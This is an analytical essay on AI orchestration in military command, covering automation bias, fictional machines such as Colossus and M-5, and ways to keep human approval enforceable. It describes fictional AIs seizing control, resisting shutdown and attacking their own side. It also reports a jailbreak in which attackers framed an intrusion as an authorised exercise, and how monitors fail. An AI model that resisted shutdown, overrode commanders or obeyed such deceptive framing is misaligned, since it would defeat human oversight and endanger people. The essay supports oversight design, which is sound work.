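Dependence can begin well before anyone picks a target. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. One team used Donovan, a system running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network, and asked it for a plan near the start. The plan looked sound but didn't account for limits on resources. The players noticed this after half an hour, and one still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

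In another exercise that month, student strategists had to respond to a Chinese cyberattack. They overlooked Taiwan, and Donovan's output never mentioned it. A planning tool can therefore leave its users' oversights uncorrected while giving them the impression that it has checked their work.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. GPT-4o is also several generations old, so its mistakes are weak evidence of how well a current model would plan. Their claim that such systems are inherently unable to handle unprecedented situations looks much too strong. The player's deference is less likely to be out of date, since better plans would, if anything, encourage it.

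The US Air Force has compared human and machine plans more directly in a series of experiments called DASH. A general involved in an early trial said the software produced plans much faster, but some were not fully viable. The Air Force later reported that human teams took about 19 minutes and 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software was up to 90 percent faster, and the best machine solutions reached 97 percent viability and tactical validity.

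That comparison is between the best software and typical people, and a tactically valid plan may still serve the wrong purpose. But if the figures hold up in combat, a commander would be foolish to ignore the software. She would also find it hard to stay alert for its mistakes, because with 20 plans a night and a 3 percent failure rate, she would receive an unsound plan roughly every other night, among dozens of good ones.

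Richard and colleagues point out that conflicts between individually valid plans are especially easy to miss. Suppose one agent plans strikes and another plans surveillance. The strike plan might depend on the surveillance drone being in place at 02:00, when the surveillance plan has it refuelling. Human staff officers often discover such conflicts when they talk to each other, but if an orchestrator coordinates the agents, the commander may see only the combined plan.

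### When approval stops being a decision

Richard and colleagues argue that when people approve almost all of a system's recommendations, the system has in effect taken over the authority to decide. This claim is slightly too strong. Approval rates rise when a system becomes more reliable, as they note, but also when approving becomes a habit, so the rate alone isn't enough to tell which has happened.

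Suppose an orchestrator makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are bad. One officer examines them properly and rejects 15 of the bad ones, along with 5 good ones. Another officer doesn't read them but rejects 20 at random to look diligent. Both approve 98 percent of the recommendations, but the first officer stops 15 bad ones while the second stops an average of 0.4.

An officer is making the decision only if he would have answered differently had the recommendation been bad. To do so, he needs enough information to recognise a bad recommendation, an alternative to choose, and enough time to intervene. He must also be able to reject the recommendation without being punished for slowing things down. If any of these is missing, the software has in practice made the decision, even if he rejects 10 percent of its recommendations. Richard and colleagues sensibly recommend recording each rejection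 and the reason for it, which would fairly quickly expose an officer who is leaving the decisions to the software.

A commander may also leave route changes to the software and review only attacks. This is ordinary delegation, and it is better than pretending to review 40 route changes a night. "Making human authority enforceable" considers how she could decide more in advance.

### Human staffs also frame and filter

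Defenders of these systems can reply that no commander has ever seen everything. Staff officers discard reports, summarise the rest and usually present a few options, one of which they prefer. Soldiers can also confirm one another's mistakes. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos opposes letting machines decide to kill, but he thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him.

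Human staffs also filter what a commander sees, so it is unfair to compare the software with a perfect staff. But this doesn't show that the two kinds of filtering are equally safe. A commander knows which of her officers is too cautious and which one exaggerates, and she can ask them what they left out. They sometimes disagree in front of her. She can also question a language model, but it may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the original choice. Human staffs also vary, so an error in one headquarters may not occur in the next, whereas the same software can omit the same kind of target at every headquarters that uses it.

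This gives an enemy a reason to study the filter. Talbert took part in an exercise in which an AI system monitored a hotel's cameras for the team playing the enemy. A man from the other team lowered his head, put on a simple disguise and left by a side door. The system ranked the footage from that door below what looked like better matches from other cameras, so nobody looked at it. After another sensor suggested that he had gone, an analyst rewound the recording and recognised his uneven walk. The analyst could do this only because the system had kept the low-ranked footage and let him open it.

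## How fiction has pictured machines that come between commander and force

Novelists and film-makers put machines between commanders and their forces long before anyone could build an orchestrator. Six works from 1962 to 1985 each depend on a different failure. They can't show how likely these failures are, because the writer chooses what breaks. But to make the plot work, the writer has to decide who may give an order, what transmits it and why nobody can take it back, which are questions engineers sometimes leave open.

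### Recalls that the crews never accept

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), an American general goes mad and orders his bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The order reaches the crews through a radio device called the CRM 114. Major Kong, who commands one of the bombers, thinks his radio operator is joking. He asks whether the man has today's code and then goes to look at the message himself. The check is sensible, but it can only confirm that the message is genuine. The base did send it in the right code, and Kong can't tell from the code that the general had no right to send it.

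The president then asks why nobody has called the planes back. Humanities Institute's *Dr Strangelove* explains that after the attack order, the bombers receive only messages that begin with the correct three-letter code, so that the enemy can't send them false ones. Only the general knows the code. There are 26³ = 17,576 possibilities, and the bombers are less than half an hour from their targets, so headquarters would have to send about ten codes a second to try them all. A British officer finally works out the code, and all the surviving bombers turn back except Kong's, because a missile has damaged its radio.

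The CRM 114 in *Dr. Strangelove* doesn't reword messages, so it isn't an intermediary controller, and it works as its designers intended until the missile hits. The problem is that Kong's bomber carries on with the attack when no code arrives, whereas a nuclear weapon with a permissive action link stays locked without its code. Exempting recalls from the code would let the Soviets stop any attack by radio, so giving the president a copy of the code would have been a much better fix.

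In *Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler that Sidney Lumet filmed in 1964, an equipment fault rather than a person's madness causes an American bomber attack. The bombers fly to holding points during an alert and go no further without a positive order, which the fault sends to one group. By the time the president reaches the lead pilot by radio, the crews have passed the point after which they must ignore spoken orders, since the enemy might imitate a voice. In the film, the pilot's wife also begs him to turn back. He flies on and destroys Moscow.

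The pilot's training is hard to fault, because a genuine recall and a good imitation would sound the same to him. Imitating a president's voice is far easier now than it was in 1964. He needed to receive the recall through a channel he trusted as much as the one that had carried the attack order.

*Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail-Safe* shouldn't count as independent warnings. Kubrick based his film on Peter George's novel *Red Alert* (1958), and George sued over the resemblance between *Fail-Safe* and his book. The case was settled out of court.

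### Computers that replace the people with the keys

*WarGames* (1983) opens with two missile officers who receive a launch order and don't know that it is a drill. One of them won't turn his key because he wants to confirm the order by telephone before he kills millions of people. The Air Force counts this as a failure. Because too many crews fail in the same way, engineers persuade it to remove this human check and have a computer launch the missiles.

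A teenage hacker then breaks into the computer and starts what he thinks is a game. The computer fills the screens at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, with Soviet missiles that don't exist. The general in charge is preparing to retaliate when the computer's designer persuades him to wait and find out whether the first American bases have been hit. The bases answer the telephone, which shows that they haven't. This is the most useful scene in the film for anyone designing an orchestrator, because the telephone doesn't depend on the computer that controls the screens.

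Something similar had happened in reality on 9 November 1979, when data from an exercise scenario appeared on NORAD's live displays as a large Soviet attack. Officers checked with the warning sensor stations, which had detected nothing.

In the film, the computer next tries to launch the missiles itself by guessing the codes. Nobody dares to unplug it, because the missiles will launch if it goes silent. The designers had assumed that silence would mean an enemy had destroyed headquarters. The Soviet Perimeter system relied on a similar inference but reportedly left the last step to people.

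Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, opens after the United States has given a computer called Colossus sole control of its nuclear missiles and sealed it inside a mountain to protect it from sabotage. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, both computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. Soon Colossus is giving orders to Forbin, the scientist who designed it.

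The seal keeps Forbin out just as well as it keeps out saboteurs. His team deliberately left out an off switch because an enemy could have used it too. Biyani and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in their shutdown tests. Colossus also remains fairly faithful to its purpose of preventing war, but its makers had never told it what else they cared about.

### The ship that attacks its own side

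In *The Ultimate Computer*, a 1968 episode of Star Trek, Captain Kirk has to let a new computer called M-5 run his starship during a fleet exercise. At first it does very well. *Star Trek Re-Watch The Ultimate Computer* (2010) quotes the science officer, Spock, who says the ship reacted faster than any human could have made it, but adds of computers, "I have no wish to serve under them." Another officer congratulates M-5 and "Captain Dunsel", using the show's slang for a part that serves no purpose.

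This half of the episode, the more interesting one, depicts dependence on the machine rather than revolt by it, but the writers then drop the subject. M-5 mistakes the exercise for a real attack, and its inventor turns out to be as unbalanced as his machine. A reviewer in TrekToday's *The Ultimate Computer* complains that the madness lets the writers avoid asking what would have happened if the computer had worked. A naval commander who approves forty good recommendations in a night faces that question.

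In the second half, M-5 destroys a ship, and Starfleet, suspecting that Kirk has lost his mind, gives the rest of the fleet permission to destroy him. Kirk can't explain, because M-5 also controls his radio. People naturally attribute a ship's actions to its captain. If an orchestrator that carried the commander's messages attacked the wrong vessel, her own side might have no way to learn that she hadn't ordered the attack.

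In Trekipedia's *The Ultimate Computer*, Kirk gets his ship back by arguing with the computer M-5 until it realises that it has committed murder. M-5 lowers the ship's shields as a punishment, and Kirk's crew disconnect it.

### The commander who thinks he is training

In Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* (1985), a boy named Ender is learning to command a space fleet by fighting battles on a simulator. The display accurately shows him where the ships are, and the ships follow his orders. But his last battles are real, and the officers who run the school haven't told him. They believe that anyone who understood the enemy well enough to win would be too compassionate to do it knowingly. In the final battle Ender destroys the enemy's home planet, hoping his teachers will find this so ruthless that they dismiss him.

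Ender controls the fleet but does not command it. The officers set the purpose of the war and decide what losses to accept, while he moves the ships without knowing that the losses are real. His order reaches the fleet exactly as he gave it, so a read-back wouldn't help. It would only repeat an order he meant to give in what he thought was a game.

A real display is unlikely to hide an entire war from a commander, but it can hide smaller facts that also matter, such as how old a contact on the map is. A commander who trains and fights on the same screen also needs an unmistakable sign of which she is doing.

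### Comparing the failures

| Work | Who holds authority | Where the machine sits | What causes the failure | Does a human regain control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dr. Strangelove* | The president, though the plan lets a general act without him | Between headquarters and the crews | The radio blocks any recall without the code | Over every surviving bomber but one |
| *Fail-Safe* | The president | Between headquarters and the crews | A fault sends the order, and training blocks the correction | Not in time to save Moscow |
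| *WarGames* | The president, though a computer holds the keys | Between the general and both his missiles and his screens | The computer can't tell a game from a war | Yes, once the computer gives up |
| *Colossus* | The president, until he gives it away | In the commander's place | The makers left no way to stop it | No |
| *The Ultimate Computer* | Kirk, under orders to let M-5 run the ship | Between the captain and his whole ship, radio included | The computer takes an exercise for an attack | Yes, after many deaths |
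| *Ender's Game* | Senior officers | Between Ender and the fleet | The officers disguise a war as training | The officers never lose it, and Ender never fully has it |

Only *WarGames*, *Colossus* and *The Ultimate Computer* depend on a machine that pursues a goal against people's wishes. In the other three works, the equipment does what its designers or users intended, apart from one fault and one missile hit, and people cause the rest of what goes wrong. Three of the plots also depend on an exercise being confused with a war. M-5 and the computer in *WarGames* treat exercises as real, while Ender thinks a real war is an exercise.

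In nearly every case, people also chose the arrangement for a decent reason. They wanted to keep out false messages, protect the controls from sabotage or react faster than a human crew could. Armed forces give much the same reasons today.

### Reagan's question about *WarGames*

According to *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016), President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday he met his security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks, but described the film's plot instead. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey told him a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought.

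Fifteen months later Reagan signed a directive on computer security, NSDD-145. According to Kaplan, the directive put the National Security Agency in charge of protecting the country's computers, including private ones. Representative Jack Brooks objected, because the agency was supposed to spy only on foreigners, and Congress passed a law overriding the directive.

The order of events is clear, but how much the film contributed to them is harder to establish. CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) contains an early draft and a cover note dated 7 September. According to the note, a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 telecommunications policy, and the group first met on 29 August. The draft extended the policy to computers, which the note calls a significant change. Neither document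 mentions the film. The Associated Press (2015) recalled that in the same year the FBI was tracing real break-ins, including one at the nuclear weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, to someone in Milwaukee.

Some officials already knew about the danger. The official who prepared Vessey's answer knew that the National Security Agency had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned about networked computers in 1967. He later told the screenwriters that their plot was plausible, because officers who wanted to work from home at weekends would leave a connection open. So the film probably brought the president a warning that experts had been giving for years. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls this the "WarGames effect" in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald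 Reagan's Cybersecurity*. He found that many scientists who advise film-makers hope to frighten the public into supporting a cause.

The directive, The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), deals with interception and unauthorised access. The released text does not cover who, or what, may launch a missile, although the hacker in the film can nearly start a war only because engineers have replaced the missile officers with a computer.

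Lawrence Lasker, one of the screenwriters, told MEL Magazine that the general who ran NORAD had liked the film's message about keeping humans in the loop, and had complained that the Defense Department kept pressing him to take them out for the sake of speed. This account relies on Lasker's memory of a conversation decades earlier. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, claims in the same article that more humans went back into the loop after Reagan saw the film, but he offers no evidence.

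Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched *WarGames* with Reagan, called it the only film he knew of that had affected the president's thinking in office. But he also wrote in The Washington Times (2018) that it reinforced a fear of nuclear weapons Reagan already had.

### Stories that armed forces use

Some armed forces now use fiction deliberately. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) reports that the US Marines were using science fiction to imagine future wars and the Army Cyber Institute was presenting possible threats in graphic novels. Military academies were teaching *Ghost Fleet*, a 2015 thriller by P. W. Singer and August Cole in which hidden flaws in Chinese-made microchips cripple American weapons. France's defence ministry set up a "Red Team" of science fiction writers in 2019, and in 2023 a British defence laboratory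 published short stories it had commissioned from Singer and Cole.

Military writers also use short fiction to discuss command. The Marine Corps manual with the lieutenant and the ravine opens with a story, as does Strachan's article on underwater drones.

Writing a short story can be useful because the writer has to fill in details that a requirements document can leave out. Suppose an officer writes a page about the midnight change of watch in the strait. She has to decide what the relief operator's screen shows, and she may realise that she doesn't know whether it would show the weapons rule. If the engineers don't know either, she has found a gap in the design with an afternoon's work.

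However, a story can't show that the gap would matter in practice, and its author may choose an exciting failure over a common one. There is also little public evidence that officers who read or write such stories go on to build or buy better systems.

### Do these stories mislead policy?

The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, warned in 2018 that popular stories about AI focus on humanlike machines and on extremes of hope and fear, which could distort public debate and regulation. The uproar over Hamilton's imaginary drone supports the warning, since the familiar plot may have helped convince people that the story described a real test.

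A more expensive example is the shield against nuclear missiles that Reagan proposed in a 1983 speech. He took language for the speech directly from reports by a council led by two science fiction writers, Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle. According to New America, the government spent billions on the project with very little to show for it. Two other science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, thought the shield was technically impossible. The council's reports were proposals, not stories, so they don't prove that fiction misled the president, but they do show how far a vivid idea can get without engineers' support.

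For military command, the most misleading picture is the single machine mind that suddenly rebels. Colossus announces its demands, and M-5 opens fire in front of the fleet. The failures that researchers have measured in language models are mostly less dramatic, such as a summary that omits a prohibition. Testers thinking of Colossus may check whether a drone would attack its operator but not whether it still retains its weapons rule after midnight.

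The endings also mislead. Kirk talks M-5 into surrender, and the computer in *WarGames* gives up on nuclear war after playing noughts and crosses against itself. Such endings are more plausible than they used to be, because a written argument can change what a language model does. But an enemy can also send arguments to the orchestrator, so this susceptibility to argument is as much a weakness as a remedy.

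The usual defence of such stories is that they expose assumptions designers have stopped noticing. This is convincing for only some of the works. The main lesson of *Colossus* is that nobody should build such a machine, which few people dispute. *Fail-Safe* is more useful because it raises the question of whether crews and machines would accept a genuine recall that arrived late and by an unusual route, which a navy could test in an exercise.

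## Making human authority enforceable

Suppose the manual for the drone in the strait says that an operator must approve each attack before it happens. The naval commander has read the manual, and her screen has an "approve" button, but the drone's computer can fire the missile whether or not anyone presses it. The navy has a rule that requires human judgment but no mechanism to enforce it. Such a mechanism would make it impossible, or at least very hard, to fire the missile without her approval.

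Burak Oktenli writes in his Modern War Institute article that Directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow human judgment, but nothing in the hardware guarantees that anyone exercises it in time. Without a mechanism to enforce it, a rule depends on the machine's software behaving as its makers expect. Rules are still needed to establish who may approve an attack and on what grounds.

### An authorization gate

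Oktenli's remedy is an authorization gate, a check outside the AI system that blocks an action unless valid human permission is present. He puts it outside because of a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. State-linked attackers got past a model's safeguards by convincing it that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise, and the model carried out most of an intrusion against about thirty organisations. The same deception wouldn't have worked on a circuit that compares a code with a list. Oktenli would anchor the gate in hardware that the AI doesn't control. The gate can also work without access to the AI's internals, which suits a navy that buys software it can't fully inspect.

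Before a high-stakes action, the system would have to pause for a fixed time and abort if no permission arrived. The permission required would depend on the stakes. A drone might move or collect sensor data freely, but a strike near civilian infrastructure would require a person's explicit approval. The system could therefore act, hand the decision to a human, hold, or abort.

In the strait, it might work like this. At 03:10 the drone's software proposes to attack a vessel labelled contact 7.

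1. The drone's computer sends the gate a request that names the contact, its position and the weapon.
2. The gate compares the request with the limits that the commander signed at 20:00. If the vessel is outside the permitted area, the gate aborts the attack.
3. Because an attack is high-stakes, the gate looks for a permission that covers contact 7. It finds none, so it holds for 30 seconds and sends her the request with the drone's video.
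4. If she approves, her console returns a signed permission for one attack on contact 7, valid for 60 seconds. The gate checks it and connects the firing circuit.
5. If she refuses or doesn't answer, the gate aborts the attack and the drone continues its search.

Civilian developers are building similar gates for AI agents. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes one that compares a signed approval with the outgoing request and marks the approval as used, so that nobody can use it twice. The permission's short lifetime also matters. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (2026) points out that many access systems decide in one step and act in another, so a permission granted in one situation can take effect in a different one. If a fishing boat comes alongside contact 7 after the commander approves, her permission is still valid even though the attack is no longer the one she approved. She would need live video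 to notice the boat and a way to withdraw the permission.

The gate could also determine what the relief operator may do at midnight. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes electronic credentials that grant less authority each time someone delegates it, while the accountable officer at the top remains on record.

However, the gate checks the permission, not the target. If contact 7 is a ferry that both the software and the commander mistake for a patrol boat, the gate will allow the launch. The gate also needs its own sources of information. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a safety filter can fail together with the planner it supervises if both rely on the same corrupted data. If the enemy has fooled the receiver that supplies the gate's position, the gate will compare a false position with the correct limits.

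Oktenli also warns that harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm, and it isn't clear that his design solves this. Suppose the drone flies closer to a patrol boat, circles it and switches on a targeting radar. Each step might count as low-stakes, yet the boat's captain could reasonably open fire. The gate would have to evaluate the whole sequence, which is much harder than checking one request.

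### Jamming, self-defence and many requests at once

If jamming cuts the link, the drone can attack only with permission the commander stored in the gate beforehand. She therefore still has to choose between protecting the convoy and keeping control, and the gate enforces her choice.

Jamming can also corrupt the drone's data. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compared two ways to keep small drones apart when satellite navigation is poor. Restricting their manoeuvres brought no measurable gain in safety, partly because it interrupted longer collision-avoidance manoeuvres that the software had learned. Correcting the software's input data reduced near-collisions by 90 percent. Avoiding a collision is a different task from approving an attack, but a navy that buys a gate should probably also pay for better position data.

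The gate is harder to apply to urgent self-defence. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and appears 9 kilometres away arrives in 30 seconds, so a 30-second pause that ends in inaction could lose the ship. Oktenli requires more permission for actions that might do more harm, but inaction can do harm too. Firing at a missile usually risks little and may save hundreds of people, so it should need less permission than firing at a boat. The commander could authorise firing in advance at anything that approaches at an altitude below 50 metres and a speed above 200 metres per second. This rule would exclude airliners but not a friendly fighter flying low.

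Requests can arrive faster than the commander can answer them. Suppose eight vessels approach, the drones send eight requests at once, and she needs 12 seconds for each. She can answer two within the 30-second limit, and the other six lapse. The gate still prevents any attack without her permission, but the orchestrator sets the order of the requests on her screen and so determines which attacks she has time to approve. She could approve attacks on several vessels together or share the work with other officers. An enemy could still fill the queue with cheap decoys, and a commander who sees requests lapsing will be tempted to approve them faster.

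### Synthesized command

In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University call the standard demand for human approval of lethal force "as obvious as it is wrong", because the approval comes too late. By the time a request reaches the commander, software may already have positioned her forces and ranked the targets, so she can only choose from the options that remain.

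They also think that approving every intermediate step would sacrifice too much speed. Whether it would depends on the size of the fleet. If two vehicles make a total of 40 changes a night and each approval takes 12 seconds, the commander spends eight minutes on approvals. If 40 vehicles make 40 changes each, she has 1,600 approvals, which take more than five hours of a six-hour night.

Their alternative, synthesized command, builds human choices into the software beforehand as constraints and weights. The 12-mile limit is a constraint, and the penalty for risking the boat, which the engineer set at 8, is a weight that the commander would set instead. The software could show her that the boat goes north if the penalty is below 6 and south if it is above 6, so she could pick a plan without having to think in penalties.

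Annett and Giordano also describe an agent's behaviour mathematically, as a spectrum *A*(*f*) in which lasting elements such as the commander's intent have a low frequency *f* and quick reactions have a high one. A weighting *W*(*f*) strengthens or weakens each part, and the result is the system's actual behaviour, *S*(*f*). A high weight at low frequencies and a low weight at high ones would keep a drone on its mission and dampen its sudden reactions, though a sudden reaction may be the right one. So far this is closer to an analogy than to a design. They don't explain how to measure the frequency of a decision to reroute a boat, and they report no tests.

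Annett and Giordano's position is closer to Oktenli's than the 2026 article suggests. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), they gave software more latitude in gathering intelligence but required immediate human evaluation and approval for engaging targets, as well as cutoffs that could halt a mission. These requirements are very nearly a gate. Like Oktenli, they want authority built into the system instead of left in a policy document, and they would vary the machine's freedom with the stakes.

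Annett and Giordano now want authority "embedded within system logic", while Oktenli wants the binding check outside it. Oktenli's argument is stronger for weapons, because anyone who can manipulate a model may also be able to manipulate limits inside it. But embedded authority suits the search better, because many small choices matter there and an outside check would have no single moment to control.

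The gate delays each attack by up to 30 seconds, often at the worst possible time, but doesn't delay routine movements. Synthesized command might take an afternoon of planning and almost no time at 03:00, unless something happens that the commander didn't anticipate when she set the weights. She must then stop to reset them or let the vehicles continue with outdated ones. In 2025 Annett and Giordano accepted that human involvement would cause some delay and argued that it allowed better judgment. A navy could sensibly use weights to direct the search and require the gate before any weapon is used.

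### Run-time assurance

Engineers already have a well-developed way to enforce some kinds of limits, called run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified controller takes over when a complex one is about to exceed safe limits. *GURU* (2026) traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001 and engineers have since applied to aircraft and spacecraft. An aviation standard, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), specifies a monitor, a switch and a recovery function. The F-16's ground-collision system works this way, with the pilot as the complex controller.

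The monitor has to act before the machine reaches the limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop. If the boat heads for the 12-mile line at speed *v* and can slow down at a rate *a*, it is safe only while its distance *d* from the line satisfies

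*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*)

With a deceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, the boat needs 100 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and 400 metres to stop from 20. The monitor can repeat this check many times a second without any information about why the boat is heading for the coast.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the backup controller needn't be as capable as the complex one, provided it can keep the machine safe or make it safe again. Engineers can therefore verify a small backup program thoroughly and replace the complex controller without repeating that verification. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the extra parts add cost, can themselves fail and give attackers another way in. They advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job.

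The US Air Force Test Pilot School helped test a version called Guardrails on a modified F-16 in September 2024. As the aircraft nears a limit, Guardrails gradually blends the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*). In one test the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then descend below 18,700, and the aircraft stayed between the two. In other tests he steered towards a boundary on the map, much like the 12-mile line, and Guardrails turned the aircraft to fly alongside it. Guardrails completed all 14 test points, although the aircraft sometimes exceeded its acceleration limit by a fraction of a g. The software's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its simplified model of how the aircraft responds.

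Run-time assurance suits altitude, speed and boundaries because an engineer can write each as an inequality. It can also cover some parts of a mission. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave simulated cars checkpoints to reach, areas to avoid and a limited fuel budget, then inserted faulty high-level commands. Monitors that watched only for dangers such as collisions detected none of these faults. A monitor that predicted whether the car could still complete its mission raised the success rate from about 44 to 73 percent. A monitor that checked only the present state detected many of the faults but didn't improve the success rate, often because it intervened too late.

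An order's purpose, unlike its limits, can't be written as an inequality. If the orchestrator misreads the purpose, the boat can stay inside every limit all night while it searches for the wrong thing. A pilotless aircraft can fall back on level flight, but the orchestrator has no obvious equivalent, because there is no simple, verified interpretation of an order. Richard and colleagues recommend formal checks mainly for a mission's limits, because goals in ordinary language aren't specific enough for formal proof.

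### Logs that tie actions to orders

When a limit fails to stop a mistake, investigators need to find out where the mistake began. An order-to-action log numbers every order, task, request and action, and links each entry to the one that caused it.

| Entry | Record | Caused by |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | The commander's signed order and limits | |
| 17.1 | Orchestrator's task: the drone searches the northern half | 17 |
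| 17.2 | Drone's request to attack contact 7, with video | 17.1 |
| 17.3 | The commander's permission, 03:10:22 | 17.2 |
| 17.4 | Missile launch, 03:10:25 | 17.3 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar structure for software agents, which records the agent that made each request, the authorisation it used, the time and the outcome. Software can then search for any action that doesn't trace back to a human order. A gate could block such an action before it happens.

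A complete chain, like a signature, doesn't prove that the order kept its meaning, so the log also needs the orchestrator's assumptions and the plans it rejected. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information, and that whoever operates the orchestration layer be responsible for keeping the records coherent. But the orchestrator shouldn't write the only record of its own conduct, so the gate and the vehicles should keep separate logs that the orchestrator can't alter.

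*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) notes that rules for car software already require this kind of traceability, while AI agents in robots and drones face no equivalent requirement. It predicts one will probably come only after an accident.

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, argue that tracing a recommendation to its data is necessary but doesn't explain why the action was morally right. They are correct, but justifying the action is a person's responsibility. The log must record who that person is and what information they could see.

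### What tests of these systems assume

Testing should show whether the gates, monitors and logs work before anyone depends on them. Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They concluded that the practices rely on eight assumptions and that AI agents weaken all of them.

| What testers assume | How an agentic command system can undermine it |
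|---|---|
| Similar actions are interchangeable, so a test of one covers the others | Two transfers look alike, but one moves a repair unit and the other leaves the main attack unprotected |
| They know what information the system will receive | The system chooses which sensors to consult |
| The set of connected systems is fixed | An ally's system joins, with its own rules of engagement |
| Repeated tests are comparable | Two staffs enter the same problem and get different plans |
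| Results stay valid until somebody changes the system | Accumulated memory changes its behaviour while the software stays the same |
| The goal stays fixed | The system reorders priorities during the operation |
| Parts that work separately will work together | Plans that are sound separately conflict when combined |
| A person can supervise it | Recommendations arrive faster than an officer can examine them |

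The assumption that safe parts make a safe whole can fail badly. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output less than 3 percent of the time from either of two models alone, but 43 percent of the time by combining them.

They propose replacing the broad claim that a system is safe with ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support. Three concern what the system may do: its role is limited, testers can recognise a bad plan even when the final answer looks fine, and software checks serious actions against formal rules beforehand. Another three are that testers can distinguish changes in the system from random variation, find their cause, and correct them in time. The last four are that testers can measure how a group of agents differs from its parts, inspect the messages between agents, trace failures to their source, and detect unexpected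 abilities or goals.

The list is sensible, but the evidence behind it is limited. Richard and colleagues used public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. They chose their interviewees through personal contacts. They ran no experiments of their own, so they inferred that agents weaken the eight assumptions instead of measuring it. Many of the methods they suggest are new and untested in military command. They make no claims about human supervision, which they identify as the largest gap.

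### Approval that expires

A passed test applies only to the system tested and the conditions of the test. Suppose testers put 300 attack requests through an orchestrator and it handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. If the supplier then installs a new model, they have no test results for the system in service.

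Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that testing can take longer than building the next version, and that small changes in training data can shift a model's behaviour significantly. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development. This could prevent problems from being discovered late, but the companies could ignore the advice, so the military would still need its own tests.

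Richard and colleagues propose that approval should expire under conditions set in advance, and that the remaining uncertainty should have a named owner. A new model, an additional agent or a measured change in behaviour could each trigger a new review. To detect gradual change, testers could keep a frozen copy of the approved system and regularly give it a sample of the inputs that the fielded system receives. If the copy keeps the drone 12 miles from both coasts but the fielded system no longer keeps that distance from one of them, the fielded system's accumulated memory has probably changed.

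When approval expires, the orchestrator shouldn't necessarily be switched off, because a convoy may depend on it that night. Its authority could instead be reduced, so that it still proposes search plans but needs the commander's approval for each one. The hardest part is deciding how much the system must change before approval expires, which Richard and colleagues leave open. If the threshold is too strict, approval will lapse every few days and officers will learn to renew it without checking the system, while too loose a threshold will leave approval in force after the system has become substantially different from the one that was approved.
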